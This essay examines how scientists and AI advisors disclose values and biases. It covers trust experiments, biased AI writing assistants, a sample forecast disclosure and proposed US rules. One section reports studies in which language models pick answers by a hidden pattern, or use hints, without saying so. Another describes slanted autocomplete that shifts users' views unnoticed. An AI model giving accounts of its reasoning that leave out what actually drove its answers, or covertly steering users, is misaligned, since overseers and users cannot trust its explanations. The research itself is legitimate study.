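Some philosophers hope that scientists will earn trust by admitting their values. Elliott, McCright and colleagues (2017), in *Values in environmental research*, tested this with a fictional scientist, Dr. Riley Spence, who studied BPA, a chemical in plastic bottles and food cans. In one experiment, 494 Americans read a slide on which Spence concluded either that BPA harms people or that it doesn't. In another, 482 read a slide on which he recommended stricter or looser regulation. Some slides also stated his priority, either economic growth or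 public health.

No group trusted Spence more when he stated his values. When he assessed the science, trust fell by 0.89 points on a seven-point scale if he said he put growth first and by 0.46 points if he said he put health first. When he recommended a policy, trust fell by 1.05 points for growth and 0.27 points for health, though the drop for health could have been due to chance.

Sharing Spence's values didn't always make people trust him more. People who put public health first trusted him 0.92 points less if he stated the same priority and then concluded that BPA was harmful, perhaps because they suspected him of finding what he wanted to find. Their trust did not clearly drop if he stated that priority and found no harm.

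That suspicion could be reasonable, so lower trust doesn't prove that disclosure failed. Elliott and colleagues measured trust in Spence, not whether readers became better at judging the evidence on BPA. They tested only one chemical, with paid online participants, and call their results exploratory. In their first experiment, Spence's conclusion affected trust more than his values did. People trusted him 1.33 points more when he reported harm. Daniel Hicks and Emilio Lobato repeated that experiment in 2022 and also found more trust in a scientist who reported harm.

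Disclosure can also make the advice itself worse. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people estimated the value of jars of coins with help from advisors who had seen the jars more closely. Some advisors earned more if the estimate was high. These advisors suggested about 20 dollars on average when the estimator would not learn of their conflict of interest, and about 24 when they knew the estimator would. Estimators discounted the advice after a disclosure, but not by enough, and they did worse than estimators who didn't know about the conflict. Advisors may have exaggerated more to offset the discount they expected, or because they felt freer to do so once the estimator had been warned.

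An AI advisor may not be immune to this. To check, an auditor could request the wage forecast 30 times with a notice that a disclosure will accompany it and 30 times without the notice, then compare the averages. The city staff who run the advisor also need monitoring, because disclosing that they excluded some studies might make them feel freer to exclude more.

### Warnings about biased AI

Two recent AI studies seem to conflict on whether warnings work. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Williams-Ceci and colleagues (*Science Advances*, March 2026), describes experiments with 2,582 people. Participants wrote about social issues while an AI assistant offered slanted autocomplete suggestions. Their attitudes moved toward the position the suggestions favored, and most did not notice the slant or its influence. Warning them about the bias, before or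 afterward, did not reduce the shift.

Warnings did make a difference in the experiment reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026). The participants were 2,144 Americans who held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each person discussed the belief with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue for the economists' view and stay truthful.

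| What people read first | Average fall in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| ChatGPT's training data leans toward the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus facts linking OpenAI's chief executive to that party | 0.86 |

The two partisan warnings cut persuasion by 23% and 28%. A general notice that AI systems can be biased had no detectable effect.

The two studies may have found different results because a warning helps people resist only when they can see what to resist. The partisan warnings named a side, and ChatGPT argued openly with people, who wrote more and argued back harder after the strongest warning. An autocomplete tool finishes people's own sentences, so they have no opponent to argue with. The same suggestions had less influence when shown as static text, which means part of the effect came from people writing the slanted views themselves.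 This explanation is plausible, but the studies also differed in their topics and warnings, and confirming it would take an experiment that varied one thing at a time.

A council briefing falls somewhere in between. Members can see its conclusions and dispute them, but they can't easily see what it left out.

Resisting an AI's advice doesn't necessarily mean judging better, since the people who resisted ChatGPT were resisting the view that most economists hold. DiGiuseppe and Robison also told Republicans that the model leaned left and Democrats that it leaned right, using only true facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans read about the $200,000 he gave to help reelect Joe Biden, and Democrats read about his $1 million gift to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. A fair disclosure would have to mention both gifts, but it still wouldn't show whether ChatGPT was right about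 tax cuts.

None of these warnings specified how large a correction to make. Spence's readers knew that he valued growth, and the coin estimators knew that their advisor wanted a high number, but both groups had to guess how much these preferences had affected the result.

### The case against transparency

In *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John argues that scientists sometimes shouldn't be transparent. Most people can't check scientific claims and have to rely on the institutions behind them. Many people also have a mistaken picture of science, in which good scientists never argue about how to present their data. When they see how scientists really work, they may stop trusting well-supported claims. John's example is the 2009 leak of climate scientists' emails from the University of East Anglia. Critics took the emails as proof of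 fraud, although official inquiries found none.

Council members who think of an AI advisor as a calculator might react the same way. If they learned that ten reasonable choices could move the 34% anywhere from 22% to 47%, some might decide the forecast was worthless. The ChatGPT experiment also gives John some support, since true statements about a company's politics made people less willing to accept well-supported claims.

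But John's argument works best when the experts deserve trust. Rival scientists had checked the main findings of climate science for decades before the leak. Nobody has checked the council's forecast that thoroughly, and audits have found political leanings in many language models. Secrecy would protect the advisor's reputation whether or not the advisor had earned it. John's argument is more convincing against statements such as "this model leans left", which give readers a reason for distrust but no way to act on it.

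### Which rules suit a machine

Positionality statements transfer to AI worse than the other disclosure rules that social scientists developed. A language model has no upbringing or career to describe, and its account of its own values may not match what drives its answers. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed models sample multiple-choice questions in which the right answer was always (A). The models then picked (A) more often on new questions and justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic reported that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to answer a question, it acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time. Newer models may disclose such influences more often, but a reader would still need evidence from their behavior.

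Bulk testing can show whether a model's forecasts lean in one direction. A dozen published forecasts are too few to reveal a modest lean in an economist's work, but a model can answer hundreds of resolved questions in an afternoon. The results apply only to the model version and instructions that the auditor tested, so a disclosure has to identify both.

Stating value premises is the practice that transfers best to an AI advisor. Myrdal mostly used one set of premises because he lacked time, but an AI advisor can redo its analysis for a council member who puts jobs first and another who puts the worst-off first. It can also start each analysis without seeing the previous answer, which a human researcher can't do. Multiverse analysis transfers too, because it also involves repeating an analysis under different choices.

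Financial disclosure can work for an AI advisor with some changes. It has to cover both the company that trained the model (the maker) and the organization that deploys it and writes its standing instructions, or system prompt (the operator). In the wage case, the operator is the city. The economists' $10,000 threshold would be useless for a large AI company, which probably has interests worth more than that in most industries. It's better to list only the interests that the decision could affect.

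A log can provide much of the benefit of preregistration, because it shows what somebody tried before choosing a result. Suppose the advisor's estimate of the chance of losing more than 3,000 jobs averages 34% and varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If a staff member who favors the raise runs the advisor 20 times and shows the council only the lowest estimate, that estimate will average about 27%. A log that staff can't edit would reveal the other 19 runs, but not any made on a private account.

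Traceable accounts work only partly for an AI advisor. Readers can check the sources and arithmetic it cites, but its explanation of how it weighed them has the same weakness as its account of its values. If the advisor says one study raised its estimate, someone should rerun the forecast without that study and see whether the estimate falls.

### A disclosure for the wage forecast

The disclosure below is about 150 words long. The company and model are fictional, and the test results come from the earlier example of a 400-question audit.

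> The council chose the question and measures before seeing results. "Jobs lost" means how many fewer jobs there would be after two years than if the minimum wage stayed at $15. Northfield's model Tally 4 made the forecast on March 3, and the city's log has every run. City staff told the model to exclude unpublished studies. Including them raises the chance of losing more than 3,000 jobs from 34% to 44%. Northfield sells ordering screens, which restaurants may buy if wages rise. In tests on 400 past policy questions, Tally overstated the chance of bad news for supporters of government intervention by 6 percentage points and understated it for opponents by 6. If it made the same error here, the true chance of losing more than 3,000 jobs would be 28%, not 34%. The advice is to raise the wage and compensate workers who lose jobs. If you would give up more than $115,000 a year in low-paid workers'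 total pay to save one job, the advice changes to keeping the wage at $15.

The tests suggest that Tally exaggerates job losses from a higher minimum wage. A suspicious reader might expect it to play them down, because Northfield sells ordering screens and gains when the minimum wage rises. The tests are better evidence about Tally than a guess based on Northfield's business, but they are imprecise. With only 200 questions on each side, the true lean could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 13 points.

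The corrections also affect the advice. If the standard deviation of the job forecast stays at 2,500, a 28% chance of losing more than 3,000 jobs implies an expected loss of about 1,540 jobs instead of 2,000. Each job saved by keeping the 15-dollar wage would then cost low-paid workers about 160,000 dollars in total pay, up from 115,000. Including the unpublished studies raises the expected loss to 2,600 jobs and lowers the cost per job saved to about 80,000 dollars.

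A council member who would give up 50,000 dollars to save a job should vote for the raise in all three cases, so she needn't worry about the lean or the unpublished studies. A member who would give up 100,000 dollars should vote for it on the main forecast but against it if the unpublished studies belong in the analysis, so he should find out how good those studies are before he votes.

A text this short can't cover everyone. The full report could give a separate threshold for members who care most about low taxes.

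### Forecasts about AI regulation

Every AI company has a much larger stake in AI law than Northfield has in ordering screens. If the state were considering yearly outside audits of AI systems, and the council asked its advisor whether AI companies would leave, the advisor would be answering about a law its own maker would have to obey.

It isn't obvious which answer would benefit the maker. A $10 million audit costs 0.1% of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 20% for one with $50 million. A large company could therefore gain from a costly rule if smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and antitrust agency. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that he doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for safety regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions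 so that they can agree to limit AI development. The companies could sincerely want both, because an agreement among competitors might be illegal without an exemption.

A company's interest in an outcome is not evidence that its model's advice is slanted, but a slant could arise without anyone at the company ordering it. For instance, employees who rate answers during training might find gloomy forecasts about regulation more convincing. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec listed protecting OpenAI from legal harm as a goal, and a model might apply a goal like that too broadly.

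An auditor can test the model by describing a fictional audit law twice, once for AI companies and once for medical laboratories, with the same costs and company sizes. If the model predicts more departures only for AI companies, it should be able to cite a relevant difference, such as how easily each business can move. The auditor can also name the model's maker in one version and a competitor in the other.

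The council could also ask the same question of models from companies with different interests, such as one that sells access to its models and one that gives them away. Agreement would be only partly reassuring, since most AI companies have reason to dislike liability for what their models do. If the estimates differ, the disclosure can list them: "Northfield would be subject to this law. Its model estimates a 30% chance of departures, and two other companies' models estimate 18% and 22%."

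### What US law requires

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order counts a model as neutral if its developers have not deliberately built partisan judgments into its answers, unless the user asked for those judgments or can readily find out about them. Vendors can meet this requirement partly through disclosure. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), note that the order lets vendors be transparent about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt.

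In December 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance that has agencies ask vendors for documents such as model cards, which summarize how a developer built and tested a model. A Reuters headline from that month, which DiGiuseppe and Robison cite, described a plan to make vendors measure political bias. The executive order behind the guidance lists some ideas as objectionable, including critical race theory and systemic racism. A test that looked only for those ideas would miss a slant in the other direction. The order covers federal purchases, so it doesn't bind a city council.

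The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026) would reach much further, covering any company that markets AI systems. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes its main claim, that companies that steer outputs toward objectives users don't expect are likely to deceive them "absent adequate disclaimers or qualifications". According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a company couldn't bury the disclosure in its terms of service. The FTC is generally less concerned about errors caused by the technology's limits.

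Under that distinction, the FTC would probably not count Tally's lean as steering if it came from the training text and nobody intended it. But the lean would distort the council's forecast just as much as a deliberate one.

The proposal also targets state laws. Colorado's AI law can make AI companies liable when customers' use of their systems leads to discrimination. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) says that this law appears to coerce companies into altering their models' output to serve the state's ideological objectives, and that federal law overrides such a law where they conflict. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes the idea that correcting bias makes a system less accurate. Correcting bias can sometimes make a system more accurate. For example, correcting the health-care algorithm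 that used spending as a stand-in for medical need would also have made it better at finding the sickest patients.

Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF want the FTC to withdraw the statement. They argue that companies have no unaltered, objective model to return to, because developers can't make a language model useful without choosing which answers to reward. They compare the proposal to telling newspapers to change their editorial practices or print a disclaimer that satisfies the government. They argue that requiring such a disclaimer would violate the First Amendment by forcing a company to profess that it puts ideology above accuracy. They also warn that a future commission could use the same power against model outputs about climate science or vaccines.

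Another objection is that the FTC hasn't shown that anyone was deceived. Sayyed (2026), in comments published by the think tank TechFreedom, argues that the agency has to establish an implied promise of accuracy with evidence of how consumers understood it. The three digital rights groups add that the proposal cites no consumer survey. The proposal does quote advertisements, but they make different promises. xAI calls its model Grok "truth-seeking", while Anthropic describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure".

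The argument that no objective baseline exists is strong for what a model should emphasize but weaker for probabilities. If a company had trained Tally to report 29% when its own best estimate was 34%, the company would have a definite fact to disclose, whatever anyone thought about minimum wages.

The three groups do support some disclosure. They think a law requiring companies to publish system prompts might survive in court, because the text already exists and publishing it doesn't require a company to take a side. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants favored some transparency about system prompts. They consider today's benchmarks too unreliable to be mandatory. Most of the wage disclosure is factual in their sense, including the date, the staff's instructions and the result with unpublished studies. Tally's test results would be harder to require by law, because people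 can dispute which outcomes count as bad news for which side.

The FTC accepted comments on the proposed statement until July 31, 2026. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal with no effective date, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. Even a final statement would not have the force of law. It would explain how the FTC interprets the existing ban on deception, and courts could interpret that ban differently.

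The council is Northfield's customer, so it can get its disclosure without any of this by requiring it in their contract. The contract can also require access to the log and new tests whenever Northfield updates the model.
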